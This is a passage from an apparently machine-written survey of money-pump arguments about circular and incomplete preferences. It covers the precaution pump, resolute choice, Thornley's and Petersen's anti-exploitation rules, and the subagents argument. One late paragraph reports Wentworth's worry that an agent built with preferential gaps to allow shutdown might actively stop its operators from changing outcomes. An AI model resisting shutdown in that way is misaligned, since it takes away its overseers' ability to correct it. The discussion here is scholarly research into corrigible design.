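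In the example as stated, she chooses myopically, since she compares B with A and ignores the bishop's offer. Rabinowicz therefore suggested to Gustafsson that she might be wrongly confident that she would stay. Gustafsson answers with his original argument that if the sequence is irrational but no single choice in it is, the sequence's irrationality never guides her away from completing it.

This reply gives a reason to think that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, but it does not show that the amended sequence is irrational. Someone could accept Rational Decomposition and conclude that the graduate was only unlucky. The Irrationality of Single Sourings would then need an exception for predictions that are reasonable but false. The proof would fail for people who have good reason to expect to stay, though the proof would still apply to someone who has no idea what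 she would do.

### Making the loss unavoidable

If the graduate takes precautions, she refuses the recruiter and keeps A, so no one can exploit her with the two swaps. Gustafsson considers a case, from the economist Peter Hammond, in which precaution does not help. The graduate first chooses between two branches. On one she can have A− or B, and on the other A or B−. On either branch, she may end up with a soured version of something she could have had on the other. But she may also start with A and end up with B unsoured, so the trader cannot count on a profit and she may have lost nothing.

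The Precaution Money Pump avoids this problem by exploiting the graduate's precaution. Suppose her gaps between church and army careers remain even when the pay differs by a few thousand dollars. She has the good church career (A) and knows that she may receive up to four offers. The offers end if she accepts one, and she keeps A if she refuses all four.

| Offer | What she compares | What she does |
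|---|---|---|
| A−: her church career at $1,000 less | A− with going on, which may lead to A−− or B | Accepts, as a precaution against A−− |
| A−−: her church career at $2,000 less | A−− with B, which she would take next | May accept or refuse |
| B: the army career | B with going on, which may lead to B− or A | Accepts, as a precaution against B− |
| B−: the army career at $1,000 less | B− with A | May accept or refuse |

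The reasoning starts at the bottom of the table and works up. At the last offer, she can't rank B− against A, so she might take B−. To avoid that risk, she would accept B at the offer before. But that means she would earlier have to choose between A−− and B, which she can't rank either, so she might take A−−. To avoid that risk, she accepts A− at once. She has given up $1,000 for nothing, since she could have kept A by refusing every offer.

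Unlike the two swaps, this series is forcing, because rationality requires her to accept the first offer. The argument assumes little about her later rationality. If she could reach the last offer without acting irrationally, precaution would make refusing B irrational, so she could not have reached that offer rationally. Gustafsson repeats this reasoning for the earlier offers until he concludes that refusing A− is irrational. He adds that a trader could extend the series backwards, with increasingly large cuts, to make her give up a great deal at the start.

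She now exchanges her career directly for the same career at lower pay, a trade she would refuse if it were the only offer. The forced loss therefore no longer comes from swaps between options she can't rank.

Rabinowicz's model also casts doubt on the result. If the agent's gap is indecision between a ranking that puts both army careers above the church careers and one that puts both below, neither ranking supports accepting A−. She would refuse the pay cuts and take B if the army ranked higher, and refuse everything and keep A if the church did. She accepts A− only because, under precaution, every choice counts as open at each point, even in combinations that no single ranking would support. Gustafsson can reply that someone with a hard gap is not undecided between rankings and has no complete ranking to follow.

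### Earlier and later selves

Another response accepts that the sequence ended badly but denies that anyone was irrational. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence* (2012), Hedden argues that theories of practical rationality should evaluate decisions, and he uses this view to rebut arguments that infer which preferences are rational from how rational agents behave over time. In later work, which Gustafsson discusses, Hedden compares a person over time to the players of a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Both therefore defect, and both do worse than if they had both cooperated. People who think the players are rational don't infer from the bad result that one of them made a mistake, and Hedden sees no more reason to infer this about a person's earlier and later selves.

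Gustafsson replies that the players are in a dilemma only because they want different things. The graduate who hears from the recruiter and the graduate who hears from the bishop have the same preferences, and the later one knows what the earlier one chose. They should be able to avoid a result that both like less than A.

This is a good reply for the graduate, but it does not work for every money pump. The agent that Elga and Gustafsson describe expects its preference between X and Y to reverse once it learns something. Its preferences between outcomes that are certain never change, but its earlier and later selves disagree about the gambles they must choose between, much as Hedden's players do. Even shared preferences may not help if they are circular. Mr. S.'s selves agree about every pair of posts, but there is no post they prefer to every other.

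The Upfront Money Pump faces the same objection, that the better plan was never available because the agent cannot make its later self carry it out. Gustafsson grants that paying at the first offer seems rational given the agent's preferences, but again blames those preferences for the agent's inability to rely on itself.

The reply is weaker for the Precaution Money Pump. Going by her preferences alone, the graduate could refuse all four offers, but she can't rely on herself to do so because she would accept B as a precaution. A defender of gaps can therefore blame the rule of precaution instead of the gaps, and Gustafsson needs his proof of that rule to block this response.

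### From choices to preferences

Even if the graduate must accept A− and so violates the Principle of Unexploitability, it doesn't follow that her preferences are irrational. That conclusion also requires the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, according to which a combination of preferences that would force someone to be irrational in one possible situation is irrational in every situation. The gaps are then irrational even for people who never meet the bishop. It doesn't matter how unlikely such offers are, or whether the preferences do more good than harm in practice, because the argument does not concern the preferences' likely effects.

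The principle rules out a combination but doesn't determine which part of it to give up. The graduate's combination includes her preference for higher pay and her gaps between church and army careers. Gustafsson blames the gaps, which is reasonable because nobody in this dispute objects to the preference for higher pay.

The situation must also be possible, which Gustafsson calls a substantial assumption. He considers circular preferences over three populations. The first is large and flourishing. The second adds many people whose lives are barely worth living. The third contains the same people as the second and has more total well-being, but every life in it is barely worth living. If each person could have come into existence only through one exact causal history, the same additional people could not appear at the ends of different series of choices, so nobody could offer the trades. Gustafsson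 rejects this view of persons, partly because the parallel claim that each person could die in only one way is implausible.

Fullhart, a philosopher at Princeton, attacks a more general form of the inference. Under some normative theories, people should respond to their situations in ways that lead to avoidable outcomes that are bad by the theories' own aims. Many philosophers reject such theories for that reason alone. Fullhart argues that such a theory can still be consistent, guide action and serve as a standard for criticism. The argument is about theories, not preferences, but the graduate could similarly say that her preferences sometimes lead to a bad result without being defective.

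Rabinowicz's advice applies only to people who want to decide one thing at a time. These set-ups can exploit only such people, so *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books* concludes that the arguments do not establish that the constraints on preferences are inherently rational. On this view, the graduate's mistake is combining gaps with piecemeal decisions, and she could correct it by changing either.

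Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that they leave many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability unanswered. They add that the inference also needs a result showing that suitable preferences are not open to money pumps. Without that result, every set of preferences might violate Preferential Invulnerability, in which case being open to a money pump would not count against any particular set.

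### Judging plans at the start or along the way

The Principle of Unexploitability only forbids ending with a souring of what one would have had by walking away. Hammond defends a much stronger requirement, Normal-Form Consequentialism, which says that an agent follows a plan if and only if it would pick that plan's outcome in a direct choice among the outcomes of all the available plans. Elga and Gustafsson explain this requirement with a "flattened" version of the problem, in which the agent chooses a whole plan at once. A sequence of choices is acceptable exactly when the matching plan is acceptable in the flattened version.

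The two approaches differ on whether the graduate may join the army. If she chose directly among A, B and A−, she could take A or B, since she prefers nothing else on offer to either. Hammond's requirement therefore allows her to join and stay, whereas precaution forbids her to join. So Gustafsson's case against gaps cannot simply rely on Hammond's requirement, although both rule out ending with A−.

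In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Thoma argues that instrumental rationality, the rationality of taking effective means to one's ends, permits more than expected utility theory does. As Gustafsson reports the argument, backward induction and Hammond's requirement rest on different standards of success:

- On the Principle of Open Prospects, an agent's end at each time is to bring about the prospect it most prefers at that time. This supports backward induction.
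- On the Principle of Initial Prospects, the agent's preferences over the prospects open at the start define its ends. This supports Hammond's requirement.

Open Prospects and Initial Prospects can conflict. Suppose a woman prefers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, but prefers $1 million for certain to a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. Many people have such preferences, although they violate expected utility theory. She enters a draw that gives her an 11 per cent chance of getting to choose between the certain million and the 10 in 11 gamble. At the start she prefers to plan on gambling, because that gives her a 10 per cent chance of $5 million overall. If she wins the right to choose, she prefers the certain million. She should then take it according to Open Prospects, but gamble according to Initial Prospects.

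Thoma regards this kind of conflict as a reason not to adopt both standards. Gustafsson sees no problem in accepting both, because they never conflict for people who satisfy expected utility theory. He argues that if the woman's preferences force her to violate one of the standards, she is irrational, which is what the money pump was meant to show.

His reply works if the standards are two separate requirements, like keeping promises and telling the truth, but less well if they are rival accounts of the woman's ends. Someone who thinks her ends are whatever she now prefers has no reason to hold her to what she preferred before the draw, and can say that she served her ends at every point.

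The graduate does not face this conflict in the two-swap series. Open Prospects allows her to join the army and to leave it, while Initial Prospects forbids her to end with A−. She can satisfy both by staying in the army or by never joining.

### What the paid version assumes

The paid argument against circular preferences needs fewer of these principles than the argument against gaps. The free version in the table is the series of two offers in which Mr. S. uses backward induction and ends with B.

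| Assumption | Paid version, circular preferences | Free version, circular preferences | Precaution Money Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction with limited trust | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision-tree separability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preferential Invulnerability, and the possibility of the offers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Principle of Unexploitability | Yes | No, but it needs a requirement against failing the narrow test | Yes |
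| A strict preference survives some souring of the preferred option | Yes | No | No |
| A gap survives some souring of either option | No | No | Yes |
| Rational Decomposition, Future-Choice Independence and the Irrationality of Single Sourings | No | No | Yes, unless one assumes precaution directly |

The objections about unavailable plans and about selves as separate players therefore apply to the paid version as much as to the free one. Rabinowicz's counterexample does not affect either argument against circular preferences, because neither uses Rational Decomposition.

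In the free version, Mr. S. ends with B, which is not a souring of A, so neither the Principle of Unexploitability nor the Irrationality of Single Sourings applies to him. One cannot use Preferential Invulnerability to argue from this outcome against his preferences until someone defends a requirement not to end up with something one likes less than what one had and could have kept.

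## Rules that keep an agent from a dispreferred ending

An agent can follow a rule that keeps it from failing the narrow test, whether or not rationality requires it to. It can do this by remembering what it has held or by making a plan and sticking to it. Two short proofs show what each method can achieve when the agent's preferences stay the same and nothing depends on chance.

### Remembering what one has held

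Suppose an agent may refuse any offer and keep what it has. It never accepts an option that it likes less than something it has already held. This agent always passes the narrow test:

1. If it accepts nothing, it ends with the only thing it ever held, so it passes.
2. If it accepts something, its final holding is the option it accepted last. It held everything else before that.
3. When it accepted that last option, it preferred nothing it had already held. So it prefers nothing it has held to its final holding, and it passes.

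The proof works for any preferences, including circular ones, and the agent does not need to know which offers are coming. The agent therefore also passes the souring test.

For Mr. S., the rule sometimes means refusing a post he prefers to the one he has. In the free series that offers him C and then B, he accepts C. He must then refuse B, even though he prefers it to C, because he once held A and prefers A to B. In the series that offers B first, he refuses B and later takes C. He passes the narrow test both times, which he did not do using either myopic choice or backward induction.

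The rule never makes the graduate refuse a career she prefers to her current one. It lets her give up the good church career (A) for the army (B), but not the army for the worse church career (A−), which she does not prefer to the army. The same holds for any agent whose strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the rule made such an agent refuse Y because it once held X and prefers X to Y, although it also prefers Y to its current holding, Z. By transitivity it would prefer X to Z, so it would already have broken the rule by accepting Z.

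The rule also prevents an agent from passing through something worse to reach something better. If the only route to a better post is a month in a worse one, the agent stays where it is, so it passes the narrow test but fails the wide one.

### Planning for an ending

An agent that knows all the offers in advance can do better, provided that the possible endings are finite in number and its strict preferences are transitive:

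1. Take any ending. If the agent prefers another one, move to that, and repeat.
2. This search never returns to an ending it has left. If it did, transitivity would imply that the agent prefers that ending to itself, which the definition of strict preference rules out.
3. Since there are finitely many endings, the search stops at one to which the agent prefers no other.
4. The agent adopts a plan that leads there and follows it. It passes the wide test, because no other plan leads to anything it prefers.
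5. At every choice point along the way, the endings still within reach were also within reach at the start. The agent prefers none of them to the planned one, so following the plan never means acting against a strict preference between endings.

The proof allows for gaps in preferences. Suppose the graduate starts in the worse church career (A−). A recruiter offers her the army (B), and if she joins, a bishop offers her the good church career (A). She prefers no ending to A and none to B, so she can plan for either, and both plans begin with joining the army. A rule based on remembering past holdings would not have required her to join, because she could have refused the recruiter and stayed in A−, the only career she had ever held.

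Mr. S. cannot use this method, because his search goes from A to C to B and back to A. A circle does no harm, however, if there is an ending outside it to which the agent prefers no other. For example, if the department head added a fourth post that Mr. S. preferred to the other three, he could plan for that one.

### Keeping what one has

The economist Michael Mandler recommends a more cautious rule, under which an agent keeps what it has unless offered something clearly better. Mandler (2005), in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, had already linked gaps in preferences to intransitive choices that can be rational. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that agents can violate completeness or transitivity without making decisions that leave them worse off.

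The argument depends on whether "preference" means an agent's judgment about its own welfare, in which case preferences can have gaps, or what the agent chooses, in which case they can be intransitive. Both can be true of one person, such as the graduate. She turns down the army (B) when she has the worse church career (A−), and turns down the good church career (A) when she is in the army. Offered a straight swap, she would always trade the worse church career for the good one. Someone who recorded only her choices would conclude that she prefers A− to B, B to A, and A to A−, even though she never gives anything up for something worse.

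On Mandler's view, several habits that behavioural economists treat as errors follow from this caution. One is the endowment effect, people's tendency to value an object more once they own it. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) also rejects completeness as a standard, and it explains a range of these anomalies with a rational analysis of choice when preferences have gaps.

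An agent that is indifferent between options does not need this caution, because only swaps across preferential gaps can leave an agent worse off. In *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, Mandler (2009) uses this difference to define indifference and preferential gaps, which produce the same behaviour in a single choice.

Mandler's rule guarantees a pass on the narrow test only if the agent's strict preferences are transitive. With transitive preferences, the agent prefers each new holding to all the earlier ones. The rule doesn't protect Mr. S., because he chooses myopically and so already accepts only posts that he prefers to his current one. The table compares the three rules, assuming that Mr. S. accepts any post he prefers to his current one unless the rule forbids it.

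| Rule | Graduate has A, offers are B, then A− | Graduate has A−, offers are B, then A | Mr. S. has A, offers are C, then B | Mr. S. has A, offers are B, then C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept nothing worse than a past holding | A or B | A−, B or A | C | C |
| Accept only what is better than the current holding | A | A− | B | C |
| Plan for an ending to which one prefers no other | A or B | A or B | No such ending | No such ending |

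Mandler's rule leaves the graduate in A− in the second series because she never takes the first step. She passes the narrow test because she has lost nothing she had, but she fails the wide test.

### Never choosing worse than what one turned down

AI safety researchers have debated the same rules for a different reason. Many had argued that advanced AI agents will behave like expected-utility maximisers, because "coherence theorems" show that any other agent is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. EJT (Elliott Thornley), in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), denies that any such theorem exists.

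Thornley calls a strategy dominated if it is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. By this definition, the graduate's swaps from A to A− form a dominated strategy, but Mr. S.'s free swaps from A to B do not, because B pays more.

The theorems that people usually cite do not show that every agent who does not fit expected utility theory will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility theory if and only if they satisfy four axioms, including completeness and transitivity, but it does not mention dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem concerns dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. One reader objected that these results clearly concern coherence, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful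 system with preferential gaps. Thornley replied that the target was the specific claim about dominated strategies. A follow-up, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, makes that claim more precise and proves it false in general.

Money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they rely on substantive assumptions. Thornley responds to them with a policy of never choosing an option that one likes less than something one turned down earlier. The policy covers options the agent refused as well as options it held, so someone who picks coffee over the better of two teas would later refuse to trade the coffee for the worse tea.

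Thornley also proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance, and uses backward induction. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could make it act against its preferences only by ruling out Y and leaving it with Z when it prefers X to Y and Y to Z. By transitivity, the agent would then also prefer X to Z. Since both remaining options would be worse than X, an agent with foresight would have taken X.

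Thornley says that the policy protects agents from every money pump directed at gaps, but as worded it does not cover the series in which the graduate starts with A−. If she refuses the army, she has turned down nothing before that, so the policy allows her to stay in A−. She can avoid a loss by considering only what she has already turned down, but to avoid missing a gain she has to consider the options still to come.

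### A formal version

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) formally treats both losses and missed gains. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, even when its preferences permit it to. The graduate's preferences do not compel her to end with A−, so she needs a rule that makes her opportunistic. When nothing is uncertain, an opportunistic agent never follows a plan if it prefers the ending of another available plan, so it passes the wide test.

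Under Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent first finds the plans that are acceptable given its present options, then picks one that none of the others dominated earlier. When the bishop offers the graduate A−, staying in the army and leaving it are both acceptable given her present options. But A dominated A− at the start, so she stays. The second step only selects among acceptable plans, so it never makes her choose against her preferences.

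"Strong" refers to how the agent decides which plans are acceptable. Suppose a traveller prefers the train to the bus, is indifferent between the bus and the coach, and cannot rank the coach against the train. A rule that removed only dispreferred options would remove the bus but leave the coach. Petersen's rule also removes the coach, because the traveller considers it exactly as good as the bus.

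The results do not require complete or even fully transitive preferences. They require what economists call Suzumura consistency: if an agent ranks each option in a chain at least as high as the next, and the chain returns to where it began, then none of the links is a strict preference. The traveller satisfies this condition and Mr. S. violates it. For agents that satisfy it, Petersen proves the following:

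- When nothing is uncertain, naive choice with the rule always leads to an acceptable ending, and so does backward induction with the rule.
- When chance plays a part, naive choice still works if the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Backward induction works even without this condition.

The backward induction here needs a way to handle ties. When an agent cannot predict its later choice because two options tie, it solves the whole problem once for each option and picks the solution it likes best. Petersen shows that this procedure alone does not keep every Suzumura-consistent agent from a dispreferred ending, so the part of the rule that takes account of earlier plans is also needed.

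### Self-regulation for circular preferences

Of these guarantees, only the one for remembering past holdings covers Mr. S. In *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, Ahmed (2016) defends people like him with a different rule, self-regulation. As Gustafsson explains it, an agent should, if possible, avoid any choice that could lead through further permitted choices to an ending it would not have chosen directly from all those available. *Rational choice* similarly defines behaviour as rational when a person's choices permit only outcomes that the person would have chosen directly.

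The Uncovered-Choice Rule excludes A− but allows A, B and C. Self-regulation therefore forbids Mr. S. to pay in the Upfront Money Pump, but it permits him to give up A for B in the free series that offers B and then C. He does not fail the souring test but may still fail the narrow one.

Gustafsson's main objection is that self-regulation does not rebut the proof by contradiction for backward induction in the Upfront Money Pump. Ahmed replies that an agent who regulates itself avoids exploitation even if the proof shows it to be irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, since the question is whether circular preferences are rational. Ahmed also replies that an agent should take its later choices as given and pick an option that leads to an ending it would have chosen from the full set. Gustafsson answers that this is basically self-regulation again, so it assumes what Ahmed needs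 to show.

Gustafsson also turns the two gambles from his dominance argument into a series of offers that exploits an agent despite self-regulation. Mr. S. starts with the first gamble, which gives him post A, B or C with equal chances, and the exploiter offers to swap it for a slightly soured version. If he refuses, the exploiter waits for the result and then offers a twice-soured post that he prefers to the one he got. Mr. S. would accept, so refusing the first offer amounts to taking the second gamble. He prefers the slightly soured gamble to the second, so he accepts the first offer. Self-regulation cannot help, because he would not have chosen either of these gambles directly and he cannot avoid both.

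This argument depends on the payments. If the later swaps were free, Mr. S. would end with C, A or B with equal chances, which is the gamble he started with. He would also have swapped whatever he got from the gamble for something he prefers.

### Whether a lost option should still matter

Thornley's policy, Petersen's rule and the approach of remembering past holdings all make an agent's choices depend on options that are no longer available. This conflicts with decision-tree separability. Gustafsson defends that principle against resolute choice, of which he finds six different descriptions.

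| What adopting a plan does | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| The agent follows the plan even where it prefers not to. | Choosing against one's preference at the moment of choice is irrational. |
| The agent changes its preferences to fit the plan. | If an agent must give up its preferences to escape exploitation, the argument against them has succeeded. |
| The agent can no longer depart from the plan. | People can still depart from their plans, and binding oneself would be an extra option that the series does not include. |
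| The agent has a second-order preference for steadfastness. | Any such preference already belongs among its overall preferences. |
| The agent cares whether it keeps to the plan. | Having made a decision in the past is no reason to keep to it. |
| The agent follows the plan unless it prefers not to. | If it does not prefer to follow the plan, departing from it does not seem irrational. |

Mr. S. needs one of the more demanding versions. In the free series that offers C and then B, suppose he plans to accept C and refuse B. This plan leaves him with C, which he prefers to A, the outcome of backward induction. The philosopher David Gauthier justifies following a plan of this kind on the ground that it leaves the agent with something better than he would have had without it. Gustafsson grants that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan, but denies that it is a reason to follow it later.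 By the time the head offers B, Mr. S. is choosing between C and B rather than between C and A, and he prefers B to C.

Mr. S. might answer that his preference between B and C depends on what he has given up, and that he prefers keeping C to having B after giving up A. Gustafsson replies that the loss of A is a sunk cost, as it was for the graduate in the army, so it is irrational for Mr. S. to let it decide between the two posts. Gustafsson still considers it irrational for anyone who prefers more money to pay for something they could have had for free, but paying for something that is no longer free need not be irrational.

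Mr. S. still has A when he receives the first offer in the Upfront Money Pump, but Gustafsson argues that he should already treat the loss of A as a sunk cost. Mr. S. can predict that he will lose A whatever he does now, because if he refuses to pay, he will take B at the next offer.

Gustafsson uses fairness to explain a case in which past options seem to matter. The economist Mark Machina describes a mother with one treat and two children. She is indifferent about who gets it but would rather toss a coin than simply choose. After the coin favours Abigail, the mother prefers giving the treat to her. Abigail's getting the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from her getting it without one, so the mother's preference depends on the outcomes themselves and not on past options.

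The objection about sunk costs is much weaker when applied to the graduate. People who honour sunk costs typically pass up something they would now prefer, as Mr. S. does when he refuses B, but the graduate passes up nothing she prefers when she stays in the army. She has to decide somehow, and remembering A does not make her worse off by her present preferences.

Gustafsson does not need to deny this, because his proof that she should not have joined the army needs only the premise that leaving it would not be irrational. He argues that her reason for not planning to end with A− was that she could have had A, which no longer applies once A is gone. To block the proof, a defender of gaps has to claim that rationality requires her to stick to her plan, not just that it permits her to. Gustafsson notes that Rabinowicz, who suggested following a plan unless one prefers not to, stresses only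 that it is rational to expect oneself to do so.

Thornley can accept the weaker claim because the coherence arguments about AI predict that advanced agents will have complete preferences, whereas Gustafsson argues that rational agents must have them. The prediction requires that these agents' choices will not depend on options that are no longer available, which is a factual version of separability. An AI agent that followed Thornley's policy would make this false, even if nothing required it to follow the policy.

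### Pressure to fill the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps has a reason to get rid of them. In their example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. The friends score three of the toppings as follows.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

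As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have a preferential gap between anchovy and each of the other two. They therefore refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David objects.

Wentworth and Lorell propose that the friends sign a contract in advance, under which John gives up his first veto with one probability and David gives up his with another. If they choose the probabilities well, they will have anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Suppose that on half of all evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, on a quarter they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni, and on the remaining quarter they have anchovy and get no offer. Without a contract, they eat mushroom and anchovy half the time each. If David always gives up his veto and John gives up his with probability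 one half, they eat mushroom a quarter of the time, anchovy half the time and pepperoni a quarter of the time. John's average score rises from 1.5 to 1.75, and David's from 2 to 2.25.

The graduate's career options have the same structure, with A corresponding to pepperoni, A− to mushroom and the army to anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell argue that whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third, some randomised way of filling the gaps makes better outcomes more likely. If no three options are related in this way, a utility function can represent the preferences. They conclude that agents with such gaps, or their designers, will tend to fill them.

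The contract prevents a missed gain. Even without it, John and David never swap a pizza for one that they jointly like less, so they would pass the narrow test. Wentworth and Lorell also point out weaknesses in their argument. It assumes that the friends agree about which offers are likely, and that they think only of the current pizza when they trade but of future pizzas when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this combination makes sense if a designer, or evolution, shapes the preferences before any trading begins.

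In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley objects that Wentworth and Lorell consider only a myopic rule, under which any of an agent's internal rankings can veto a trade. Thornley suggests a rule that compares whole sequences of trades. The agent avoids a sequence if another available sequence leads to something higher on at least one of the agent's rankings and lower on none. A graduate who starts with A− would then join the army, because keeping A− is worse on every ranking than ending with A. After that, she could stay in the army or take the good church career. She avoids the missed gain without having to rank the army against the church.

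Wentworth doubts that the gap survives in any useful sense. Commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he argues that an agent following Petersen's rule picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though its preferences were complete. This matters for Thornley's proposal to use gaps to design AI agents that do not resist shutdown. Wentworth worries that such an agent would initially choose either a plan in which someone presses the shutdown button or one in which nobody does, and would then actively prevent its operators from changing the result.

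Petersen replies that following a plan does not show that an agent preferred it. A mule that cannot compare hay with water may set off towards the hay. Anyone watching can then predict where it will end up, even though it could just as well have set off towards the water.

This reply works less well when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the graduate gives up A for the army without expecting any further offers, and the bishop then offers her A−. An extended version of Petersen's rule makes her refuse, because she knows she could have had A. She behaves as though she preferred the army to A−, although she cannot rank them. Petersen proves that this effect has a limit when nothing depends on chance and the agent's strict preferences are transitive. If the options fall into groups so that the agent can rank any two options within a group but none across groups, then however the series of offers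 grows, the agent's choice remains open between at least as many options as there are groups. For example, if the graduate can rank all church careers against each other and all army careers against each other, but no church career against an army career, the best career in each group stays open to her.

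## Whether the argument keeps its force without a payment

Thornley's policy and Petersen's rule steer an agent away from certain outcomes whether or not anyone charges for the trades. Critics and defenders of money pumps disagree about whether the charge matters, and Gustafsson has held more than one view on this.

When he proposed in 2013 to replace the series of trades with a single choice, he treated the payment as inessential. Paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational only for someone who prefers being richer. A woman who has decided to give away her fortune, and doesn't mind who gets it, loses nothing she cares about if a trader takes $60 from her. Paying is bad for Mr. S. only because he prefers the post without the payment, and he also prefers A to B.

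By 2022, Gustafsson no longer treated the two kinds of loss alike. He found giving an exploiter "a free lunch" worrying in a separate way. Merely ending with something one likes less than the outcome of another plan was not enough. He admits that money pumps would be much easier to build if it were enough, but he thinks such a standard would prove too much.

### A dollar more at every step

His reason is the endless series of offers. Suppose a trader offers a woman one dollar after another. She can stop at any time and keep the total, but if she never stops, she has to return it all and pay a dollar of her own.

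| What she does | Final gain | Wide test | Narrow test | Souring test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the first dollar | $0 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stops after 10 offers | $10 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Stops after 1,000,000 offers | $1,000,000 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Accepts every offer | −$1 | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The narrow and souring tests agree about every plan, so the series gives no reason to think that a loss must involve a payment.

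Some critics use the last line of the table against money pumps in general. It seems rational to accept each dollar, and someone who accepts them all ends up paying for nothing. If so, even faultless preferences are open to exploitation. Gustafsson answers with a short proof:

1. Suppose that rationality requires her to accept every offer.
2. She can then predict that she will accept all the later offers if she accepts the first, so accepting it leads to a loss of one dollar.
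3. Refusing it leaves her with what she has, which she prefers. Accepting the first offer is therefore irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

Ordinary backward induction can't start here because there is no last offer, but the proof doesn't need one. To show that rationality does not even permit her to accept every offer, Gustafsson adds a rule of caution, under which it is irrational to choose one option over another if the first may lead, without further irrational choices, to something she likes less than anything the second may lead to. If she were permitted to accept every offer, taking the first dollar might lead to a loss, while refusing it could not.

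Neither proof shows where she should stop. A rule of always ending such a series at the first opportunity would be dangerous, because a trader could begin by offering to go away for 50 cents, and anyone following the rule would pay. Gustafsson tentatively answers that she should refuse to pay and then refuse the first dollar as well. He thinks she should discard any reason that she would not find convincing later, and that every reason for going on has this fault. Such a reason supports either accepting everything or stopping at a particular sum, and when she reaches that sum she will see nothing special about it.

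She could instead choose at random when to stop. If she gave herself a one in a thousand chance of stopping at each offer, she would be practically certain to stop eventually, with about $1,000 on average. Gustafsson prefers this to picking a large number in advance, but warns that she may be tempted to draw again when the result is to stop.

His preferred answer leaves her with nothing when she could have had a million dollars. Many people would call that worse management than losing $60 to a dean. Neither the Principle of Unexploitability nor the narrow test forbids it. Both avoid condemning faultless preferences by not counting forgone gains, however large.

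### Limiting the principle to finite choices

Someone could keep the wide test by limiting it to cases with finitely many options. If the trader makes only a thousand offers and lets the woman keep all the money, she takes every dollar and passes the test.

A principle about money would need the same limit, because wherever she stopped in the endless series, she would break a rule against ending with less money than she could have had. But the limit gives Mr. S., who has no favourite among just three posts, no reason to accept the wide test.

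Denying that anyone could get through infinitely many offers may not avoid the difficulty. Gustafsson notes that it can also arise in a single choice among infinitely many options.

The narrow test needs neither of these answers. Andreou's complaint that such a baseline is ad hoc remains, but it applies whether or not the baseline includes a payment.

### How far the losses can grow

In the story that opens Gustafsson's book, the dean collects $60 in bribes each round. When the victim has his full professorship back, the dean nods towards the contract for the assistant professorship and rubs his fingers for another bribe. If the victim keeps paying, his losses exceed a year's salary of $5,000 during the 84th round. Without the bribes, the 252 exchanges in those 84 rounds would leave him as a full professor at his original salary.

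Free exchanges only move Mr. S. around the circle. Suppose he would pay at most $100 to get from B back to A. Then ending with B instead of A is roughly as bad for him as losing $100, and another three hundred free exchanges would return him to B without increasing the loss. His payments to the dean, however, add up, and two rounds cost him $120.

Foresight would protect him from the dean, but not from Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, a long series of offers in which an agent pays over $1,000,000 to keep A. The last offer is C for one cent. Each offer added at the beginning moves the result one step around the circle and adds a cent to the price.

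| Number of offers | Final holding with prices | Final holding without prices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C for $0.01 | C |
| 2 | B for $0.02 | B |
| 3 | A for $0.03 | A |
| 100,000,000 | C for $1,000,000.00 | C |
| 100,000,001 | B for $1,000,000.01 | B |
| 100,000,002 | A for $1,000,000.02 | A |

The full series has 100,000,002 offers, but the agent accepts the first one and never receives the others. If the trader made the same offers without prices, the agent would keep A and lose nothing. With one fewer offer, it would end with B, as it does when there are only two offers.

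Gustafsson does not think the size of the loss matters. He mentions a complaint from 1974 that money pumps need only lead to negligible losses, and agrees with Schick that any payment is enough for the argument. On this view, the exploitation signals irrationality, regardless of the amount. Large losses still make one defence less attractive. Levi compares the cost of circular preferences to a tax, and Mr. S. might accept a small tax for preferences he considers reasonable, but he would find it harder to accept losing two hundred years' salary.

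In a single series, however, the free ending can be worse for the agent than the paid one. The Upfront Money Pump works because the agent prefers A− to B. If the fee is a dollar, the paid series leaves Mr. S. with A−, a full professorship minus a dollar, and the free series leaves him with B, an associate professorship. Taking out the money therefore need not reduce the loss, although this comparison is less decisive than it would be for someone with transitive preferences, because Mr. S. also prefers B to C, and C to A−.

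How much a person can lose without paying also depends on their preferences. The self-torturer, whose preferences run in a circle through 1,001 settings, can move from comfort to agony without paying anyone. With preferential gaps, there may be no limit. Mr. S. keeps returning to the same three posts, but each swap in Chang's merit pump brings a new option, so the pump can keep making a person's options worse.

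### What the trader gains

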